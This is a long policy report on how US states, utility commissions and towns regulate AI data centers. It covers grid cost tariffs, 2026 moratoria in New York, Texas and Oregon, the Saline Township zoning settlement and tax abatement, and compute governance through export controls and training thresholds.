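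Data centers can also lower their share of grid costs by using less electricity for a few hours a year. Many large customers pay for power lines and plants according to their demand when the whole system peaks. A data center that predicts this moment and switches to its own generators can avoid much of the charge. If the utility has planned for the lower demand, it can build less, which benefits everyone. If it has built enough to serve the data center at full power, the cost stays the same and other customers pay more of it.

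### When a large customer lowers other people's bills

Where a utility has spare power plants and lines, a data center can lower other customers' bills instead. If it paid $50 million a year toward the fixed costs, each of the million households in the example could pay $50 a year less. Martin and Peskoe concede that a data center might in theory overpay, but they doubt that a utility could attract one on those terms.

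The historical evidence is more favorable to data centers than that review suggests. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that inflation-adjusted electricity prices had generally fallen in the states where electricity use had grown most since 2019. An Amazon-funded study concluded that the Amazon data centers it examined paid their utilities more than it cost to serve them. Virginia's legislative auditors, who had no corporate sponsor, found in 2024 that data centers were paying their full share of costs under the rates then in effect.

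But the same auditors expected growth in data centers to raise a typical household's bill by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation, because utilities would have to build many new plants and lines. Much of the disagreement probably arises because most of the reassuring evidence comes from years when many utilities had capacity to spare. Where utilities now have to build, as in much of PJM's territory, how well other customers are protected depends on the contract.

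### Tariffs for large loads

Martin and Peskoe recommend that commissions stop approving special contracts and put all new data centers on a published tariff. Outside parties can examine a tariff in an open proceeding, and the commission can revisit it whenever the utility asks for new prices. Several utilities have adopted such tariffs for large loads, usually with a long contract, a minimum bill, collateral and a fee for leaving early.

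Two adopted tariffs show how the terms vary:

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion Energy Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's decision | July 2025 | November 2025 |
| Customers | New data centers above 25 MW | Large customers of 25 MW or more |
| Contract length | 12 years, including up to 4 years to reach full power | 14 years |
| Minimum bill, as a share of contracted demand | 85% | 85% for lines, 60% for power plants |
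| Start | 2025 | 2027 |

In Ohio, AEP first proposed a minimum of 90% for ten years. Technology companies objected that the proposal singled out data centers even though factories that run around the clock cost just as much to serve. The two sides then offered the commission rival settlements, and it chose the one supported by AEP, consumer advocates and the commission's staff. Applicants must also show that they can pay. After the decision, data center requests in AEP Ohio's territory fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the drop may have been real projects that moved to other states, but its size suggests that many of the requests were never serious.

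AEP Ohio delivers electricity without owning power plants, so its tariff covers only the cost of lines and does not address PJM's capacity prices. Its neighbors also have a complaint, because PJM divides part of the cost of regional lines among utilities according to their demand. If AEP builds for data centers that never arrive, utilities in other states pay some of the cost, and the Ohio tariff does not reimburse them.

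Dominion owns power plants as well as lines, so the 60% minimum matters. If the whole $2 billion in the example had gone into lines, an 85% minimum would leave each household paying $36 a year, compared with $96 under a 60% minimum if the money had gone into a power plant.

Contract length is a weakness of both tariffs. A utility that writes off a $2 billion plant evenly over 40 years still has $1.3 billion to recover when a 14-year contract ends. If the data center then closes or moves its work elsewhere, the remaining customers may have to pay for the plant, unless the utility can sell the power to someone else.

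Commissions in Wisconsin and Minnesota have looked at a stricter approach, in which the utility builds power plants or storage for particular data centers and charges those customers directly, according to Power Magazine. This avoids some of the argument over how to divide costs, as long as the utility can keep the dedicated plants separate from the rest of its system.

### What legislatures can change

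A state utility commission has only the powers that state law gives it. Most states forbid utilities from favoring or penalizing particular customers, so a commission that wants to treat data centers differently needs evidence that they create different costs or risks. FERC applied a similar test in 2024, when it rejected a separate class for cryptocurrency operations because the utility had not shown that they were riskier than other customers of the same size. A state legislature can remove that obstacle by creating a separate class for data centers itself.

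Glosser reports that by early 2026, 27 states had bills pending on how to evaluate, price or connect large loads. Idaho's House Bill 911, which takes effect in July 2026, is among the clearest. It allows a utility to serve a new load above 50 MW only under a contract that the commission has approved. The contract must pass a "no harm" test, and the customer must pay for every plant, line and substation that the utility would not have needed without it. The customer must also provide enough financial security to protect other customers from stranded costs, the cost of equipment that no longer has a customer to pay for it. The commission still has to decide what the utility would have built anyway, and a utility near a growing city can argue that it needed much of the new capacity regardless.

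Legislatures can also weaken a commission's control. Kansas allows special rates on the ground that they bring jobs and tax revenue, even if they don't cover the utility's costs. Utah lets a data center buy power from an outside developer, with the regulator's approval, if the local utility can't serve it.

Texas has gone further than most states in regulating how large customers connect to the grid. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, covers new customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, show that they control the site and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. In an emergency, the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), can have power cut to those that connected after 2025 before it resorts to blackouts for homes. It can also tell large customers to switch to backup generators.

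The law also addresses the problem of peak hours. Texas divides much of its transmission cost according to each large customer's demand at one moment in each of the four summer months. The legislature told the Public Utility Commission to review whether this method still makes every customer pay a fair share. Most of the Texas grid lies outside FERC's control, so the state can do all this without the uncertainty over federal authority that other states face.

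### Tax breaks

More than 30 states exempt data centers from sales tax on some of their purchases, usually including servers. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so a 6% sales tax would bring in $1.8 billion from a 1 GW site, and more each time the company replaced its chips. Virginia's exemption cost $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the state's legislative auditors. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, counted at least ten states that were losing more than $100 million a year by 2025.

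Supporters of the tax exemption argue that companies choose where to build data centers partly by state taxes, and that a state without the exemption would collect nothing because the company would build elsewhere. This is plausible for any one state, since its neighbors offer the same break. The argument is much weaker for all the states together, because most of the data centers would still have to be built somewhere. States compete for projects, and companies keep much of the benefit of the exemptions.

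States have found it difficult to repeal tax exemptions for data centers. In 2024 Georgia's legislature voted to suspend new exemptions for two years, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill. Ohio's legislature voted to end its exemption in 2025, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed that part of the budget. Minnesota compromised the same year by taxing the electricity large data centers use while extending their equipment exemption.

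Because a company must apply for the exemption, a state can attach conditions to it, such as a minimum number of jobs or a standard for energy use. The conditions give the state some influence even over a site that generates its own electricity and has little to do with the utility commission.

### Moratorium bills

According to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026), lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by July 2026. Only the bills in Maine and New York reached a governor, and neither governor signed.

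Maine's legislature voted in April to ban new data centers of 20 MW or more until late 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the struggling town of Jay, and the legislature failed to override the veto.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would have paused state permits for one year for new data centers of 20 MW or more. It would also have set energy efficiency goals and construction labor standards, and created a separate class of utility service for large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed further work, and she issued a narrower order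 instead.

### New York's order

New York became the first state with a statewide data center moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. The order requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing applications for discretionary permits (those it may refuse) from data centers that use or can use 50 MW or more. It covers new sites and expansions.

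The order relies on the State Environmental Quality Review Act, which makes agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. They normally do this one project at a time, but Hochul directed the Department of Public Service to prepare a single study of data centers as a group, covering energy, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) explains that agencies will use this study when they assess individual projects.

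The moratorium ends when the department submits the study and its findings, so "one-year" is approximate. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, write that the study is due within 12 months, while Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) says the order sets no fixed deadline. Either way, a late study would prolong the pause.

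Several kinds of project can still go ahead:

- those whose applications the state had already declared complete by July 14;
- those that need no discretionary permit from the department;
- data centers mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* examples of quantum computing and the state-backed Empire AI consortium.

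Local governments can still issue zoning and building permits, but these are of little use to a developer who also needs a state permit. A company can't avoid the restriction simply by leaving the words "data center" out of its application, because the department may ask it in writing whether the project involves one. Companies can still build data centers just under 50 MW, though the legislature's lower threshold would have made that harder.

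The order is probably easier to defend in court because it applies only to incomplete applications; New York law sets deadlines for many permit decisions once an application is complete. A developer could still argue that the state is using the review to impose a ban that the legislature never enacted.

The next day, President Trump demanded that New York reverse the decision, and Hochul refused within hours (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). Trump argued that the order would send jobs and tax revenue to other states (King, 2026, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*). His demand had no legal force. To lift the pause against Hochul's will, opponents would need an act of Congress or the state legislature, or a court ruling that the order was unlawful.

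By May 2026, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to New York's grid, including more than 8 GW requested in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026). Many of these data centers may never be built. New York is also a fairly small market. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* contrasts it with Virginia, which has 11,275 MW in operation, and notes that a moratorium in one of the larger markets would matter much more. None of the three largest AI sites is in New York, so the order has probably done little so far to slow the frontier AI companies.

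### Pauses in Texas and Oregon

Texas is a much bigger test. On August 3, 2026, Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT to audit data centers that wanted to join the grid, and to approve no connections until they finished. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reports that the audit covered 250 to 300 projects with a combined demand of about 200 GW. That is more than twice the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served, and more than the 138 GW that PJM bought for its entire region in its latest capacity auction, so much of it must be speculative.

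The order changed less than it seemed to. ERCOT had already planned to check these projects as part of a new process for studying connection requests in batches, and Abbott's order moved the checks to the front of that process and added some requirements. The order did not apply to many other projects (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). ERCOT aimed to finish the checks by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026). Abbott had also paused environmental permits for data centers, but regulators resumed their reviews in November (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026).

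In September 2026, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek stopped state agencies from selling, leasing or granting access to state land for data centers until July 2027. In October she told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing air and water permits for new or expanding data centers, also until July 2027. Most large data centers need these permits even on private land, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Kotek wanted time to consider her advisory committee's recommendations and for the legislature to act in its 2027 session. Amazon, which has more than a dozen large data centers in eastern Oregon, said the pause could deprive the state of thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in investment.

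All three pauses came from governors, who can act faster than legislatures because they direct the state agencies that issue permits. However, if a governor issues an order alone, that governor or a successor can usually withdraw it without anyone else's approval. Lasting rules on who pays for the grid require a statute or a commission decision. Virginia, the largest market, may soon debate a three-year moratorium that a state senator proposed in October.

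A statewide pause also overrides places that want data centers. The small city of Umatilla, Oregon, has more than 20 data-center projects in operation or development, about a fifth of the state's total. A week after Kotek's directive became public, five of its six city council members voted to declare a state of emergency over the tax revenue the city might lose. Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) reports that in the resolution, the council asked Kotek to reconsider immediately and authorized the city manager to pursue the matter in court.

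## What can a town or county stop?

Umatilla's council wanted data centers that Oregon had paused. More often, local governments try to keep data centers out. They have real power to do so, because a company usually can't build until the town or county approves that use of the land. But state law limits the grounds for refusal, and a developer can sue a local government that refuses on other grounds. A small town may give in without losing in court, as Saline Township, Michigan, did in 2025.

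### Zoning and site plans

A zoning ordinance divides a town into districts and lists what owners may build in each. A company that wants to put a data center on farmland usually needs the elected town board, city council or county board to approve a rezoning. Board and council members have wide discretion and can consider whether the town needs a data center at all.

The company also needs approval of its site plan, the drawings that show the buildings, roads, drainage and noise barriers. A planning commission often makes this decision. In Michigan's townships, the elected supervisor appoints the commission's members with the board's approval. The commission has much less freedom than the board, because Michigan law requires it to approve a site plan that meets the ordinance's standards, even if the project is unpopular.

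Elected officials may never vote on a data center if the zoning already allows it. In Lyon Township, northwest of Detroit, the planning commission approved a 1.8-million-square-foot data center, and residents then tried to recall the township board. One board member answered that the project "never came to the Board for a review or vote" (ClickOnDetroit, 2026). In June 2026, Allen Park's planning commission rejected the site plan for a 26 MW data center (Cunningham, 2026, *Data center site plan denied in Allen Park*). In October, Van Buren Township's planning commission approved Google's 1 GW site near the Detroit airport, which was the project's last major permitting hurdle (House, 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*).

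Some local governments cannot use zoning to stop a data center. Texas counties generally cannot zone land, so rural residents there may have no local board that can refuse a project. Michigan's public universities are largely exempt from local zoning, so when the University of Michigan planned a $1.2 billion data center in Ypsilanti Township, the township could do little more than pass a resolution asking the university to build elsewhere.

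### Moratoria, water and tax breaks

A local moratorium gives officials time to write rules before applications arrive. Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month pause in 2026. Courts tend to accept a pause with a clear purpose and an end date. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A moratorium helps less once a developer has its approvals, and boards don't always want one. In Lowell Township, Michigan, where Microsoft had proposed a data center, the board voted 5–2 against a six-month moratorium, and residents filed recall petitions against three of its members, FOX 17 reports.

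A city that owns the water and sewer system can refuse to extend service to a site outside its borders. This power matters less than it used to, because a data center can cool its chips with a closed loop of liquid that needs little new water. In August 2025, Tucson's city council denied city water to a large data center called Project Blue by refusing to annex its site. The developer switched to a design that used much less water and continued under the county's zoning.

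Local governments have the most freedom when deciding on tax breaks, since a company normally has no right to one. A 1974 Michigan law lets a township create an industrial development district and cut a company's property taxes there for up to 12 years. The state created these abatements for manufacturers with many workers, whereas a data center employs few people relative to its value (Gardner 2026, *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*). Van Buren Township's board gave Google a 12-year abatement on top of a three-year construction period, according to the Belleville Area Independent. Refusing an abatement makes a project more expensive but doesn't forbid it. In Minnesota, Google won approval for a data center after protests had twice delayed the vote, but it reduced the project and dropped its request for an $80 million tax break (Tom's Hardware, *Google data center wins approval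 in Minnesota*).

### Why can't a town simply refuse?

Michigan bars exclusionary zoning, which means shutting a lawful land use out of a community entirely. A developer has to show that the use is lawful, that the community's zoning excludes it everywhere, and that the town or the surrounding area needs it. The Sun Times News reports that a lawyer advising Saline Township told residents the surrounding area could include all of Washtenaw County. The town can still win if it has no suitable place for the use. Pennsylvania has a similar doctrine, but in many other states a developer has to argue that the town's refusal was arbitrary, which is usually harder to prove.

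A Michigan town or county's safest defense is to allow data centers somewhere, under strict conditions on noise, water and distance from homes, but this can look like an invitation to developers. The city of Mason began writing such rules in late 2025, before any developer had arrived. Councilwoman Elaine Ferris said her vote was meant to protect the city, but opponents of data centers started a campaign to recall her.

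Residents can sue too, but they are often in a weaker position than a landowner who loses a rezoning vote. The landowner has a direct property interest at stake, while neighbors usually have to show that the board broke the law in approving the project. Raju (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses data center lawsuit* that an Illinois judge dismissed a lawsuit in November 2026 over the Sangamon County Board's approval of zoning for a very large data center.

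### State laws that override local rules

A state can also take the decision away from local governments, which is called preemption. In 2023 Michigan did this for large wind, solar and battery projects, whose developers can now get approval from the state utility commission instead of a local government. Dozens of townships challenged the state's rules for this process, and in November 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal (Jackson, 2026, *Michigan Supreme Court upholds renewable energy law over townships' challenge*). The law doesn't cover data centers, but it may apply to batteries built to support them, so a township could lose its power over the batteries even if it keeps its power over the data center.

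States seem unlikely to extend preemption to data centers soon. Christian Britschgi, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that preemption has worked for housing because state lawmakers were friendlier to construction than towns were. But governors are adding their own restrictions on data centers. He thinks federal preemption is more likely and cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limited local zoning of cell phone towers. Congress has passed no comparable law for data centers outside federal land, so for now a lawsuit is the more realistic threat to a local refusal.

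### Saline Township's refusal and settlement

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people south of Ann Arbor. Related Digital, an offshoot of the real estate firm Related Companies, proposed a 1.4 GW data center there for Oracle and its customer OpenAI. The buildings would occupy 250 acres of a 575-acre property. Planet Detroit (2025), a local news site, reported that several high-voltage lines with enough unused capacity already crossed the land, and that the developer called them probably the site's most important feature.

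These were the main decisions, with the options residents had at each point:

| Date | Decision | Who decided | How they got the job | What residents could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 10, 2025 | Refuse the rezoning, 4–1 | Township board | Elected | Speak at the meeting |
| Oct. 1, 2025 | Settle the lawsuit, 4–1 | Township board | Elected | Speak; later try to recall the board |
| Oct. 15, 2025 | Enter the settlement as a court order | County judge | Elected | Ask to join the case |
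| Dec. 18, 2025 | Approve the power contracts, 3–0 | State utility commission | Appointed by the governor | File comments; speak at a hearing |
| Jan. 28, 2026 | Keep the land zoned as farmland | Township board | Elected | Speak, but not force a referendum |
| March 2026 | Refuse to reopen the power case | State utility commission | Appointed by the governor | Support an appeal |
| July 17, 2026 | Grant the full tax break | Township board | Elected | Object to the State Tax Commission |

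When the board refused the rezoning, its treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and the fire department wasn't ready for it. She also said that demand for data centers was regional and that the township had no particular need for one. This argument was risky in Michigan, where a need in the surrounding area can count against the township.

The developer and the landowners sued two days later, alleging exclusionary zoning. They asked the court to stop the township from interfering with the project, and their lawyer warned that they might add a claim for damages. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, told residents that another Michigan township had recently been ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute. Such an outcome is "rare, but it's not impossible", he said, according to Planet Detroit. That sum would be about $22,000 per resident in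 Saline Township. Even if the township had won, the owners could have proposed another data center later.

Lucas thought the township was unusually exposed because it had no industrial areas. On October 1 the board voted to settle, with only the supervisor, Jim Marion, voting against. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* reports that the developer, Related Digital, had offered $9 million for farmland preservation, community projects and local fire departments, and that the board got the offer raised to $14 million. The developer also agreed not to expand the site, build a power plant on it or use evaporative cooling, and to repair neighbors' wells if its water use dried them up. The final terms limit noise to 55 decibels.

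The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge enters as a court order. Lucas called it "the lesser of two evils" in an interview with Planet Detroit. Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the township should have demanded much more or kept fighting. The board's decision is hard to fault given what the township could have lost in court. But because it settled, no judge decided whether the refusal was unlawful, and other Michigan towns still can't tell how strong such a claim would be against them.

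### The missing referendum

Michigan law lets township residents petition for a referendum after their board rezones land. Residents of nearby Augusta Township used this right to put a data center's rezoning on the August 2026 ballot, Planet Detroit reports. Saline Township's residents could not do the same, even though their board had initially sided with them.

The consent judgment allowed the data center without changing the land's zoning. But on January 14, 2026, the board voted to change the zoning map from agricultural to industrial, believing that the court had ordered it, and reversed the vote two weeks later. The township's lawyer explained that a court cannot order a town how to zone land, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026). Related Digital said the January 14 vote had never been a rezoning, because a rezoning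 would have required public notice and hearings. Under either account, no rezoning was in effect for residents to challenge by referendum.

If the board had approved the rezoning in September, residents could have gathered signatures for a referendum to overturn it. Because the board refused and then settled the developer's lawsuit, residents had fewer options. But a referendum might not have stopped the development, since the developer could have sued over the voters' refusal as it did over the board's.

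Kathryn Haushalter, who lives less than 300 yards from the site, tried to join the closed lawsuit and have the settlement thrown out, arguing that the board had voted on it in private. In February 2026 Judge Julia Owdziej refused, finding that she had waited too long and that a video showed the vote taking place in an open meeting. The minutes had wrongly placed it in a closed session. The developers' lawyer told the court that they had by then paid the utility DTE Energy a $40 million deposit and that $2 billion of equipment was on order (Planet Detroit). Courts have more reason to hesitate before undoing an approval as construction proceeds.

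### The power contracts

In October 2025, DTE asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve two special contracts for the Saline data center, one for electricity and one for energy storage. It requested ex parte approval, which would avoid a contested case. The commission received more than 5,500 comments, many of them asking for a contested case or opposing the project. More than 800 people attended an online hearing (Mathews 2025, *MPSC Approves DTE’s Application To Service Saline Data Center*). The three commissioners unanimously approved the contracts about seven weeks after DTE applied. Governor Gretchen Whitmer had publicly supported the project.

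The commission's chair, Dan Scripps, said its staff had read the unredacted contracts and made sure that other customers would not pay the data center's costs. He considered the terms as good as any that a state had approved. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Residents Disappointed by MSPC Decision on DTE Data Center Contracts* and Planet Detroit give the main protections:

- Oracle's subsidiary, Green Chile Ventures, must pay for a guaranteed amount of capacity over about 19 years, even if it uses less.
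- It must provide financial security, and pay a fee to cover stranded costs if it cancels or defaults.
- DTE and its shareholders, rather than other customers, bear costs that the data center doesn't cover.
- DTE must propose a general tariff for data centers, backed by six cost studies, which the commission will review in a contested case.

On paper, this compares well with the Ohio and Virginia tariffs, whose contracts are shorter. Placing the burden on shareholders is especially valuable because it would protect households even if the customer went bankrupt. The promised contested case will help with later data centers, but it comes too late to test the Saline contracts.

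Dana Nessel, the elected attorney general, represents utility customers before the commission. She asked it to reopen the case and hold a full hearing. It refused in March 2026, and it also refused a contested case on contracts for three battery sites that would support the data center. She appealed in April. Her main argument is that the law allowing approval without a hearing could not apply. That law covers a change in rates "that will not result in an increase in the cost of service" to customers, and according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval* (2026), DTE itself said it was not applying for a change in rates.

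In her brief of August 6, Nessel also argues that DTE's own filings show a cost increase for some customers, and that the company left out the cost of transmission investments. Oracle has said it will pay for the new transmission lines to the campus and a substation, but the public can't check how the contracts treat other grid costs. Nessel says DTE altered the conditions meant to protect households and the commission accepted the changes. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval* (2026) also lists the complaint that the commission ignored its own recent standards for data-center contracts.

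The commission says it has considered and rejected all of this before, and that decades of precedent support its procedure. It expects the contracts to save DTE's other customers $300 million a year. Davidson (2026) reports that environmental groups, which filed their own appeal, say the deal exposed customers to nearly $500 million in upfront costs. Both figures could be right, because a utility can spend heavily at first and later collect more than it spent from the new customer. But the savings depend on terms that are still redacted, and nobody independent of DTE and the commission has been able to check them. Nessel's case for a hearing is therefore stronger than her case against the contracts.

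By April the companies had secured financing and started major construction without waiting for the court. The site is due to begin drawing power in January 2027. Nessel's term ends that month, so the attorney general voters chose in November 2026 will decide whether to continue her appeal.

### A tax break worth $147 million a year

The consent judgment also required the township to approve a tax abatement. When the parties settled, they valued the project at $4.8 billion. By the summer of 2026 Oracle was asking for a 12-year, 50% abatement on a valuation of $43 billion.

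On July 14, after residents spoke against the project for nearly two hours, the board approved the abatement for only the original $4.8 billion. That would have been worth less than $20 million a year to Oracle, compared with $147 million at the full value (Bridge Michigan, *Massive data center wins local tax break*, 2026). The developer questioned whether the decision complied with the court order. Three days later, the board reversed itself and granted the abatement on the full $43 billion (Meerschaert, *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle*, 2026).

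The abatement is worth $147 million a year, or about $1.8 billion over 12 years. The township's $14 million settlement equals about five weeks of the abatement. Most of the forgone taxes would have gone to other public bodies, with about $105 million a year for state and local education and $27 million for Washtenaw County. Most of the county's voters live outside the township and had no say over the board. Oracle responds that farmland would have produced almost nothing in taxes. It expects the site to generate an average of more than $150 million a year in taxes, WXYZ reports.

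Haushalter and a lawyer, Ellis Boal, asked the State Tax Commission in August to reject the abatement. They argue that the township never held the public hearing required before creating the industrial development district (Michigan Advance, *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break*, 2026). The township had announced a hearing for September 10, 2025, but dropped it that night after the board refused the rezoning. A new hearing might not fix the problem, because a company must apply within six months of starting construction, and Oracle gave its start date as February 6, 2026. Neither the commission, whose members the governor appoints, nor the Court of Appeals appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

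### Can voters remove the officials?

Residents tried to recall Saline Township board members over the settlement and failed. Bridge Michigan counted at least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities who faced recall efforts over data centers, of whom apparently only Ferris, the Mason councilwoman, was due to face voters in November 2026.

Recall petitioners in Michigan need signatures equal to 25% of the votes cast locally in the last election for governor, collected within 60 days. Small errors can also invalidate a petition. The Ingham County clerk rejected petitions against Mason's mayor because their wording differed from the text the county had approved, and organizers had to start again (WKAR's *Recall effort continues against city of Mason mayor* (2026)). Nationally, Ballotpedia (2026) counted 33 recall efforts against 58 officials over data centers in the first half of the year.

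In September 2026, 68% of voters in a district of Independence, Missouri, recalled councilman John Perkins, who had voted for a 400-acre data center and its tax breaks. Fewer than 2,000 voters were enough to remove him. KCUR's *Independence’s AI data center decision cost another council member his seat* (2026) calls it the first recall of a council member in the city's history. KSHB 41's *Independence councilman recalled by voters in his district* (2026) describes it as probably the first data-center recall in the country to reach a ballot.

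A recall doesn't cancel the approval that provoked it. It can make other officials more cautious, but it can also punish people for decisions they had little power over. Most Saline board members had voted against the data center before they voted for the settlement, and the Lyon Township board never voted on its project.

### Refusals that held

Local opposition has stopped projects elsewhere in Missouri, KCUR reports. In Peculiar, a small city south of Kansas City, officials removed data centers from the zoning code in 2024 while a developer was seeking approval for one. In St. Charles, near St. Louis, a developer withdrew its application in August 2025, and the city council then banned new data centers for a year. Both cities acted before the developers had approval, and neither had to defend its decision under Michigan's rule on exclusionary zoning.

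Heatmap Pro, the research service of Heatmap News, found at least 25 data centers that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. There is no official national count of such cancellations. The canceled projects would have drawn at least 4.7 GW, more than twice the capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Some may have moved to another county, and others might not have been built even without opposition.

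Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, gives larger figures because it includes delays. It counted $98 billion of projects that opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Of the $64 billion of projects in its previous report, only $18 billion had been blocked. A delayed project can still go ahead, and Saline Township's own refusal lasted three weeks.

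## Who can regulate the computing power itself?

The towns, utility commissions and federal regulators that control a site's electricity cannot limit how many chips an AI company uses for training, or stop it from training a model that might be dangerous. As of early December 2026, no American law in force does either. The federal government controls exports of advanced chips, and California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. But inside the United States, a company may buy as many chips as it can pay for and decide what to compute with them.

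### Electricity limits and compute limits

A limit on a data center's power can look like a limit on the AI that a company can build, but the two are only loosely connected. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If it reaches 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in American state laws, takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

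At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents and 1.9 GW of power, or about 1.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the run would use about 78 GWh. All of OpenAI's chips together could finish it in under two days, though in practice a company would use a fraction of its chips for some weeks. A site just under 50 MW, which New York's moratorium still allows, could finish it in a little over two months.

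An electricity limit would have to be very tight and cover all of a company's sites to prevent a training run of this size. A looser limit could still slow the company's experiments and its service to users. A limit on training might do nothing for people who worry about their electricity bills, because the company could use the same chips to answer users' questions and the data center would draw as much power as before.

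### Why compute seems easier to govern than software

The best-known case for governing AI through its hardware is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost. Compute is a physical thing, and the paper names four properties that follow from this:

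- **Detectable:** training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips in large buildings that use a lot of power.
- **Excludable:** a seller or a government can keep chips from a particular user, which is hardly possible with a published algorithm.
- **Quantifiable:** regulators can count chips, and developers can count the operations in a training run.
- **Concentrated in supply:** Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced machines for printing them.

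A government could use these properties to find out who is building large models, to direct compute toward purposes it favors, or to enforce rules by withholding chips. Sastry and colleagues also warned that using these powers could invade privacy and concentrate control over AI, and they advised against regulating small-scale computing.

The first property applies more to buildings than to what happens inside them. Satellite images let Epoch AI estimate how much power a site can use, but not whether its chips are training a model or choosing advertisements. Regulators depend on the company for that information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens in AI laboratories, and proposes that the laboratories publish how they divide their compute among different uses.

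Other researchers doubted that counting operations would identify the dangerous models. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Smaller models were already outperforming larger ones. Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely. On that view, a threshold can be fairly crude if it doesn't miss many capable models and the law contains a second test.

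### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has the strongest existing power over chips. Under a 2018 law, it decides which products need an export license. In October 2022 it began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips going to China. The rules also cover many chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere with American technology.

These controls affect where chips go but don't limit how many a company may use in the United States, and they may leave more chips for American buyers. The Biden administration came closer to limiting companies' compute in January 2025, when it published a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries. Large American cloud companies could have obtained a general authorization to build data centers abroad if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May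 2025, days before companies had to comply.

Congress wrote the 2018 export control law but has little part in decisions made under it. The law exempts export rules from the usual requirement to take public comment, and the president can change policy quickly. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a far stronger chip than earlier policy allowed, to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the revenue. Voters' only say in the change was through the presidential election a year earlier.

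### A federal reporting rule that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first federal attempt to monitor large training runs in the United States. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the government about any model they were training with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they were protecting it from theft and how it had performed in safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

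The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their peak:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000.

This second requirement covered how much compute a company has in one place, which thresholds for single models leave out. It only required companies to report, and gave the government no power to refuse a cluster or halt a training run. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and Congress voted on neither the rule nor its repeal.

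### The laws that count operations

States have since written the main American rules. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed at frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. The European Union's AI Act is older and stricter, and applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, including American companies.

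| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
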